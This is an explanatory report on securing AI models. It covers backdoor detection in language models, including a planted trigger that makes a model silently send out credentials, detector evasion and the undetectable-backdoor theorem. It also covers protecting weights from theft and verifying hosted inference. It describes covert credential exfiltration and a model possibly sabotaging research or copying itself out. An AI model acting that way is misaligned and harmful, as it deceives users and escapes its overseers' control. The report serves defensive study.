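Testers can improve their chances of finding planted behaviour by varying likely trigger conditions, such as the date. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the model in *SilentCall* (2026) to send out credentials alongside its normal action whenever the system date was in 2026. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the model did so in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible reply. Standard alignment benchmarks missed the behaviour, but sampling answers at a high randomness setting, monitoring the model's tool calls and auditing its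 weights each exposed it.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI program in 2020 and published the program's final report in January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models, then ran the teams' detectors on unseen models. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

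Trigger reconstruction did well in most rounds. The best AUC was 0.91 in the first image round, 0.95 for text sentiment classifiers and 0.96 for object detection models, but only 0.71 for models that detect malicious network traffic. In the April 2024 round on language models of about 7 billion parameters, four teams reached a perfect 1.00. BAIT also averaged 0.98 in a wider test on 125 models, where older methods averaged 0.61.

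The language-model round was easier than it sounds, because each backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and NIST included a model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. That is too few models for a precise estimate, and weaker backdoors typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question answering. Even so, an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only occasionally.

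Detectors also tended to specialise. In the image rounds, some did well on one collection of models and badly on the next, although at least one team's later entries transferred better. Clean models caused false alarms when they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Methods that classify a model from statistics of its weights lost accuracy as models grew. Khilar cites a similar decline for small add-on sets of weights called adapters, from an AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

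### Detection studies from 2026

Two of the 2026 studies report high detection rates with no false alarms, but on small samples. By contrast, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports that its tool, Neural Sentinel, marked all 17 clean models as "suspicious". The tool correctly labelled four of five backdoored models and marked the fifth as "suspicious" too. Tanveer had used the same collection of models to develop the tool.

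| Detector | Model sizes (parameters) | Backdoored models identified | Clean models flagged | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Fixed trigger and fixed output |
| Khilar's weight comparison | About 360 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Trigger phrases planted by fine-tuning |
| Neural Sentinel | 124 million to 31.3 billion across the whole study | 4 of 5 | 17 of 17 "suspicious" | Direct edits to weights |

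Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Khilar's method raised none on six clean models, so its rate could be as high as 39%. The Microsoft team also tested its scanner on six models with a backdoor that makes them produce insecure code, which varies from answer to answer. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these models but not all.

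Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well their method ranked prompts, so their results do not fit the table. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on four backdoors built by other researchers, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. It also gave useful results for models that hid their abilities or censored political topics. However, the team deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A tester with a poorer collection could do worse.

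### The impossibility theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected in any practical amount of time. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

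Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company can add a digital signature check to any classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and the minor details as a signature, and a valid signature overrides the normal decision. Without the company's private key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application that the altered and unaltered classifiers would decide differently. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption on which most of modern cryptography depends. A bank that could read the weights might notice the signature check, which this construction does not try to hide, but it still could not produce a valid signature.

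The theorem's other main result covers a bank that has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These classifiers have the form

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

Here *x* is the application, and the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random numbers drawn before training. Training sets only the *w*ᵢ. A dishonest company chooses the *g*ᵢ so that, for a secret vector *k*, every *g*ᵢ · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses every sign in the sum and therefore the decision. The bank would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to distinguish these *g*ᵢ from honestly drawn ones. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network, based on a different hardness assumption.

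The theorem's weight-hiding constructions have a single hidden layer that stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer, so it does not show that backdoors in ordinary models are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, but left open whether the weight-hiding ones would. The company also has to control the random numbers, so a rule such as Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed from the training data would make the attack much harder. A user may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Adding random noise to the inputs works if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be.

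Khilar cites later proofs that extend undetectability to pretrained image models and some deeper networks, but these also assume an attacker who constructs the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison the labels of training examples. If those examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

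Kaneko's result is reassuring about what is possible in principle, but it depends on the defender already having examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model usually lacks.

### Whether to scan every model

The main objection to routine scanning is that researchers test detectors mostly on attacks they already know. Khilar's own experiments support it. When the attacker penalised high detector scores during training, the method failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change.

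Attackers can also choose triggers that the detectors were not built to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by pieces of text spread over a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model. *MetaBackdoor* exploits the way a model encodes each token's position, so it needs no particular words in the prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, with the planted behaviour already known, and succeeded only with toy backdoors. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that their scanner focuses on fixed triggers, according to AI News. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of the memorisation the scanner depends on.

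Haselhorst and colleagues found some evidence that scanning can withstand evasion. When they simulated an attacker who knew their method and trained the suspect model to resemble the trusted one, the attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. They tested only one evasion strategy, though, and Khilar's detector survived several before one defeated it without any drawback for the attacker. A better argument for scanning is that many attackers will not bother to evade it. The attackers behind the malicious repositories of November 2026 used hidden programs and edited templates that a fairly simple tool could find.

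The value of a scan therefore depends on whether attackers know how to evade it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models contain backdoors and a scanner finds 88% of them, as Microsoft's did, with no false alarms. The share of backdoored models among those that pass falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attackers know how to evade the scanner, the share stays at 1%, and users can't tell from the scan results which case applies.

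A positive result is much more informative than a negative one when the method produces a trigger, because the tester can try the trigger and see whether the model misbehaves. This also makes false alarms easy to dismiss, whereas a method that only labels a model "suspicious" gives the tester nothing to check. TrojAI found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, so a platform that scans should use several unrelated methods. Routine scanning is worthwhile as a way to reject bad models, but passing a scan is not a good enough reason to give a model access to credentials or sensitive data.

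## Controlling access to weights, data and computers

Somebody with the right password can copy or replace a model's weights without exploiting a software flaw. A platform's access controls are meant to limit who can do this, and they work in two steps. Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually from a credential such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password). Authorisation then determines what that person or program may do.

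Most platforms group permissions into roles, such as evaluator or storage administrator. Under the principle of least privilege, a role contains only the permissions that its holders need. An evaluator, for example, needs to run a model but not to download it.

Programs need identities too. A training job may read datasets and write weights for weeks with nobody present. If it runs with an engineer's credentials, anyone who takes over the job can do everything the engineer can. It is safer to give each job its own identity, with permission to access only the files it uses.

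### One request, from login to decryption

Suppose a researcher wants to test her company's unreleased model. The steps below combine common practice on cloud platforms with measures from Nevo and colleagues' 2024 RAND report on protecting weights.

A user logs in with a hardware security key, a small device that holds a private key. The login service sends a random number, the device signs it together with the website's address, and the service checks the signature. A fake login page has a different address, so a signature made for it does not work on the real site. Nevo and colleagues want users to repeat this step for every sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since they last did so.

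The login service gives an employee a token that expires after, say, an hour, and she uses it to request a test job. The platform looks up her role, which allows her to run the model but not copy it. Because the model is unreleased, a second employee also has to approve the job, so an attacker would have to deceive, hack or bribe two people. The experts RAND consulted estimated that a capable criminal group would have a 60% to 80% chance of bribing its way into an ordinary technology company.

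After the approval, the platform starts the job under the job's own identity and gives it a credential that can read one file and expires after 15 minutes. The file is encrypted. If *W* is the weights, *D* a data key and *K* a master key, the storage system holds

Enc(*D*, *W*) and Enc(*K*, *D*),

which are the weights encrypted with the data key, and the data key encrypted with the master key. The master key never leaves the key management system, a separate service that stores keys and uses them on request. The job sends this service the encrypted data key. The service checks the job's identity, records the request, decrypts *D* and returns it, and the job decrypts the weights in memory. If the company later changes its master key, it has to re-encrypt only the short data key and not a terabyte of weights.

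A stolen job credential stops working within 15 minutes. But an administrator who can edit the key service's rules could grant themselves access, so those edits also need a second approver. For systems that must withstand state attackers, Nevo and colleagues would also delay any change to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, so that other staff have time to block it. None of these steps protects the weights once they are in memory, which encryption of models in use is meant to do.

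### The credentials exposed in 2023

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a search by the company Lasso Security for tokens that developers had left in public code on Hugging Face and GitHub. The search found 1,681 tokens, which gave access to the repositories of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*.

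Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that 655 users' exposed Hugging Face tokens had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' accounts. An attacker with such a token could have replaced a well-known model with a malicious one, which users would have downloaded from the genuine account. A signature made with a key stored elsewhere would have revealed the change, but hardly anyone on Hugging Face signed models in 2023.

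In the other case, Microsoft's AI researchers published training data and models for image recognition through a SAS token, a web address that itself grants access to files in Microsoft's cloud storage. The link could have been limited to particular files, but it covered the entire storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

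The exposure began in July 2020, according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*, and Wiz, a cloud security company, reported it to Microsoft on 22 June 2023. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk (Fortune, 2023). However, the backups held credentials, and anybody who copied the backups during those three years could have tried the credentials elsewhere.

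In both cases somebody published a credential by mistake, and because both kinds of credential work for whoever holds them, using one required no sophisticated attack. A link limited to the public files would have exposed nothing private, and a token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time anyone found it. Microsoft's storage system already allowed narrow links, so the problem was how people used it. Platforms could reduce such mistakes by making narrow, short-lived credentials the default.

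The 2023 counts don't show whether attackers used the exposed tokens or how common such tokens are in 2026. The failed access controls in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face suggest that the underlying problem persists.

### Separating customers and untrusted jobs

A platform also has to control what a running program can reach. Containers are the lightest form of separation. Each gives a program its own view of the files and processes on a machine, but all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines. To escape, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which offers fewer ways in than a full kernel. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and start more slowly.

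Network rules can also restrict a job by listing the machines it may contact. A job that opens a model file from an unknown source does not need to contact the company's databases or the service that issues credentials, so the list can exclude them. If the file turns out to be malicious, these rules can confine the attacker to that job.

Hugging Face's conversion service shows how separation can fail. The service turned pickle files into the safer safetensors format, and its bot then proposed the converted file to the model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a malicious PyTorch model that let researchers impersonate the bot. They could then have replaced other users' models by sending changes to any repository that trusted the bot. Putting the whole service in a stronger container would not have prevented this if the container also held the bot's credential. A safer design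 opens the untrusted file in a job with no credentials and passes only the resulting numbers to a second program, which holds the credential and can check the numbers.

Nevo and colleagues cite failures elsewhere, including ChaosDB, a flaw in a Microsoft cloud database that let researchers obtain the keys to other customers' data. They also cite ShadowRay, a campaign against AI workloads that security researchers reported in March 2024. The attackers used Ray, a program that spreads jobs across many machines and was designed to run on a protected network. Where operators had left Ray open to the internet, strangers could submit jobs. The missing protection was a network rule, so the attackers did not have to defeat a container or virtual machine.

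Programs running on the same set of GPUs can also sometimes leak information to each other through timing and other side effects, and Nevo and colleagues list published attacks of this kind. From the third of their five security levels upwards, they therefore want weights kept on machines that the company does not share with other organisations.

### RAND's five security levels

To define RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, Nevo and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, then proposed a set of measures that should stop each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

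| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access logs, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Hardware security keys, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by two people |
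| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network or in tamper-proof devices |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after all the others had failed. If an attacker had a 10% chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating two independent layers would be 1%, and the chance of defeating four would be 0.01%. If one administrator account controlled all four, the chance would return to 10%.

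The measures come from the literature and interviews with about 30 experts, not from tests of whether systems at a given level resist attack. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues call the levels a tool for calibration and not a standard, which seems right. The lower levels make a useful checklist, but a claim to have reached SL4 would be weak evidence about the chance of theft.

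A company can also meet most of a level's requirements and still be easy to steal from, because strong encryption does not compensate for an employee who takes bribes or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server.

### Measures proposed for the highest level

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. They proposed two ways to store weights. One is a network with no outside connection, from which no more than 50 GB of data may leave each month by any route. The other is a new kind of tamper-proof device, not yet built, that would run and fine-tune the model but could not output the weights. Nobody would be allowed to work on the system alone, and the company could not recover a lost decryption key.

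In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published a much more detailed plan, a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force is a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies. Its draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

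The draft places all the development work on a network with no outside connections. Systems that handle the weights directly sit in smaller zones within this network, called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. The rooms block radio signals, two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must approve sensitive operations on weights.

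Part of the plan covers AI systems that do research. Experiments that a model writes would run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with limited privileges, so the company could run code that no person has fully reviewed without giving it access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out, but this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

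The draft also calls for accelerator chips that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, even after an attacker has taken over the host. Current products do not fully do this, and they lack a defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would reveal.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that developers can already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The facilities would use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. This conclusion is broadly consistent with the 2024 verdict because the new design has a narrower purpose. The facilities would have fixed software and limited connections, and RAND recommends them for national security,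 emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a company that trains new models or serves the public. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

Governments have also begun to take an interest. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) compares the threats to AI data centres with their existing protections. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the American policy institute IFP, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

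### Where the leading companies stood

Anthropic published the most specific company account in May 2025, reporting more than 100 security controls. These included two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the only programs that staff computers may run, and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. The controls were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. The company's policy also excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, so even full compliance would fall short of RAND's definition of SL4.

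An outside estimate from the same month is similar. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) judged that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids. Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force and talks to the companies regularly, so she is well informed, but she also has a reason to stress how far they fall short. She said that the estimate was her own and that no company had published its level.

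TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers another outside report, which concluded that neither AI companies nor existing data centres could stop state attackers from stealing weights. This fits Thiergart's estimate, since SL3 is not designed to keep them out.

There is less evidence for 2026. In its July report on protecting research ideas, RAND suggested that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower levels of a similar scale. The SL5 draft implies that nobody had reached the top level, since many of the companies' security staff helped write a plan for getting there in two or three years. None of these accounts is an independent audit. They support the view that the leading companies can resist ordinary criminals better than they can resist a determined state, but they don't provide enough evidence to rank the companies.

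### Limits on outgoing traffic

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, such as passwords. A leading model can take up a terabyte or more, so a company can make its weights harder to steal by limiting the total amount of data that leaves the systems holding them. If hardware enforces the limit, for instance through a cable that cannot carry more data, it works even against an attacker who has broken all the other protections.

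The time needed to copy a model out is

*T* = *M* ÷ (*c* × *n* × *r*),

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is how many times smaller the attacker can make it, *n* is the number of channels and *r* is the rate of each channel. A model of 1 TB has 8 × 10¹² bits. Over one channel at 1 megabit per second, with no compression, copying it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Both compression and extra channels shorten this time:

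| Compression | One channel at 1 Mbit/s | Ten channels at 1 Mbit/s each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 4 times | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 16 times | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 100 times | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

Fourfold compression is common, since many people already run models with 4-bit weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that a thief can compress weights much further. Normal compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. The team reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, and after repair its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was only 1.6% lower. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the compressed file had preserved what the model had learned.

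Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Their upper figure of 100-fold is less certain because it depends largely on how closely compressed weights matched the originals in bigger models, and a close match does not guarantee that the repaired model would work as well. Still, larger models appeared easier to compress, which is bad for defenders.

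A faster theft is also less likely to be caught. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs 93 days has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, while one who needs 5.8 days has about a 74% chance.

An attacker can get around a limit that applies to each account or connection separately by using more of them. In one of RAND's examples, for SL3, Nevo and colleagues suggest giving up to 50 approved researchers 1 GB of output a month each. Together, those accounts could release 600 GB a year, more than half of a 1 TB model, although the same passage suggests a total of less than 1% a year. The total limit should therefore be set first.

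For SL4, Nevo and colleagues suggest a hardware limit of about 5% of the model's size per year, or about 13 kilobits per second for a 1 TB model. At that rate, stealing the model would take 20 years uncompressed, 15 months with 16-fold compression and 73 days with 100-fold compression. They recommend setting the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller, and that tenfold margin now looks like a minimum. The monthly 50 GB allowance at SL5 is looser than 5% a year for any model under 12 TB, so for those models it relies on people reviewing and approving each transfer.

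A model that serves the public is much harder to protect by limiting outgoing data. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day (roughly 30 KB). A link of 1 megabit per second could carry that much for about 360,000 people. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 TB a day, three times the size of the example model, so a thief could in principle hide the weights in ordinary answers sent to accounts they control. The company then has to inspect the traffic as well as limit it. According to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that people need from it.

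To reduce the output, the draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan that a weaker model carries out elsewhere. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the answers, because text generally compresses better than weights do. In its most restrictive design, the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker one, which writes the full reply to the user. Brown and colleagues' results reduce the advantage of compressing answers, since a thief who tolerates some damage to the weights can compress them a great deal too.

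Brown and colleagues also tested defences in the weights. The most promising was a hidden watermark, which takes few resources to add and is fairly hard to remove. It can only help to identify a copy after it has been stolen.

### The cost to researchers' work

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would slow people down. Some called limits on output extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others considered reducing access that far unnecessary or impossible.

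The objection has substance, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals reads the weights directly and would break under the SL3 rules. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict compartments of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also thought government clearances were too slow for an industry with many foreign staff, and doubted that engineers would agree to move to remote data centres. The highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for research ideas would include limits on remote work, travel and communication.

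Nevo and colleagues reply that most researchers need to use the weights but not to read them. They suggest three kinds of access. Researchers could run or fine-tune a model through a service that never reveals the weights. They could run any code they like on a machine that returns at most 400 KB an hour. Or they could work without restrictions in a sealed room with no network connection and no personal devices. Under the second option, copying 1 TB would take 285 years, or almost three years with 100-fold compression. By RAND's estimate, 400 KB an hour is still about nine times as fast as a person can read, so the limit would mainly be awkward for researchers whose results are large files rather than text or charts.

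No such workaround exists yet for training one model across several sites. The computers must constantly exchange large updates, and under the SL5 draft any transfer above an enclave's limit must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this could make such training infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites once a day. They have asked for evidence on whether two encryption devices from different suppliers could make a long-distance connection safe enough to use instead of disks.

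Nobody in this debate has measured how much these rules slow research, so the estimates on both sides are opinions. Some measures are also far more burdensome than others. Narrow, short-lived tokens take little of anyone's time and would have prevented most of the damage possible in 2023, but isolated networks and sealed rooms are worthwhile only for a company that expects a state to try to steal its models.

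## Confirming which model and code a service runs

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text. A signature on the model file can't confirm which model produced that text, because the customer cannot see which file the provider loaded. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as answering with a smaller model, running the weights at lower precision, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar request. Honest mistakes look much the same to the customer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that made answers worse for weeks before anyone found it.

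A provider can offer evidence from the server's hardware or a mathematical proof of the calculation. If the provider offers neither, an auditor can test statistically whether the outputs are consistent with the claimed model.

### From measured start-up to the release of a key

Suppose a company runs its model on rented servers, and a hospital wants to send the model patient details. Neither wants the servers' owner to read its data, so the company uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), which on current servers usually covers a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has.

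During a measured start-up, the machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a protected register:

*r*ₙₑₓₜ = *H*(*r*, *H*(software)).

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on which software started and in what order.

The next step is remote attestation. The hospital sends a random number, and the processor signs a statement containing this number, the register's value and a public key created inside the TEE. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the register's value with the one it expects. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old statement. The hospital then encrypts the patient details so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them. This stops the owner from passing on a genuine statement from one machine and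 handling the data on another.

The model's weights arrive encrypted, and the company's key service makes the same checks before it releases the decryption key, so a server with altered software cannot decrypt them. A GPU needs its own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the customer verifies a statement from the processor together with a report from the GPU.

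The register normally covers programs but not the model's weights. For attestation to identify the model, the measured software must contain the expected hash of the weights and load only weights that match it. The hospital also has to know which software the register's value corresponds to. If the software is secret, attestation can show that it has not changed but not what it does with patient data.

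In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run, so outside researchers can examine them, and records the images' cryptographic measurements in a public log. A phone encrypts its request only for servers that attest to running software in the log. But Apple makes the chips and runs the servers, so users still have to trust it not to undermine the hardware.

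Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services for confidential inference on protected processors and GPUs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents confidential inference as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

### The cost of confidential GPUs

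NVIDIA's first GPU with confidential computing, the H100, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. It encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Systems with several GPUs from the newer Blackwell generation also encrypt traffic between the GPUs.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured the overhead of confidential inference on the H100. Asad and Grunseid tested the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

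| Study | GPU | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 on Google Cloud | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report drops in speed of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided by the slower speed of the confidential runs. Relative to the ordinary speed, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

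Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the wide range is convincing. Each time the main processor hands the GPU a piece of work, encryption adds at least 12 microseconds. In their test program, one step of text generation involved about 181 such handovers and took 2.41 times as long with confidential computing on. When they bundled the whole step into one handover, it took only 1.04 times as long. The calculations on the GPU were not noticeably slower. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the hardware was secure, and their employer, Confidential.ai, works in this field and has an interest in low overhead figures.

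### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Google disclosed that some AMD processors would accept forged microcode, the low-level instructions that control a chip. The flaw undermined SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. AMD released a fix, and customers can use attestation to refuse machines that don't have the fix.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs less than $1,000 and works against the latest technologies from Intel and AMD. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys, including some from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They used the keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, according to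 The Hacker News (2025). WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks earlier, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

Someone with an attestation key can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is running the expected software in a TEE. The hospital's checks would all succeed while the machine's owner read the hospital's data.

Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Both regard physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to stop. NVIDIA likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks for the H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

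The exclusion is reasonable if the customer fears a remote intruder. It matters much more if the customer distrusts the provider, who owns the machines or can pay somebody with access to them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* therefore recommends assessing a TEE's location separately from its attestation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential machine is in a data centre. This would make it harder to use a key on a machine at home, but the customer would then have to trust the data centre's staff.

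### How a proof of inference works

A cryptographic proof does not depend on the server's hardware being honest. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without listing them. It then proves a statement of the form

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *W* is the committed weights, *x* the prompt, *r* the random seed, *y* the reply and *F* the exact calculation. The proof has to be much easier to check than the calculation is to repeat.

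Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a provider claims that *AB* = *C*. The verifier picks a random vector *v* and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider changes the 50 to 51. If *v* = (1, 3), then *A*(*Bv*) is (85, 193) but *Cv* is (85, 196), which reveals the error. For large matrices, this test takes far less computation than multiplying them, and a false product passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error.

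Many proof systems use a more elaborate form of this test, called sumcheck, in which the verifier never sees the matrices. The provider commits to the numbers in the calculation and answers random questions about them. A hash of the provider's earlier messages determines the questions, so the provider cannot choose easy ones. Lookup tables handle the steps that are not simple sums and products.

The numbers in a proof are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A false result that differed from the true one by exactly this prime would look correct, so *Sable* keeps every intermediate value within limits that rule this out.

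### Proving times from 2021 to 2026

The first practical systems dealt with small image classifiers. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve generated proofs for replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month.

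The table's figures for zkCNN and zkPyTorch come from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and its figure for zkLLM comes from Karvonen and colleagues. FlashProve's time is calculated from the speed reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Year | Model size (parameters) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | 2021 | 15 million | 88 seconds per image |
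| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model |
| zkPyTorch | 2025 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| FlashProve | 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens |

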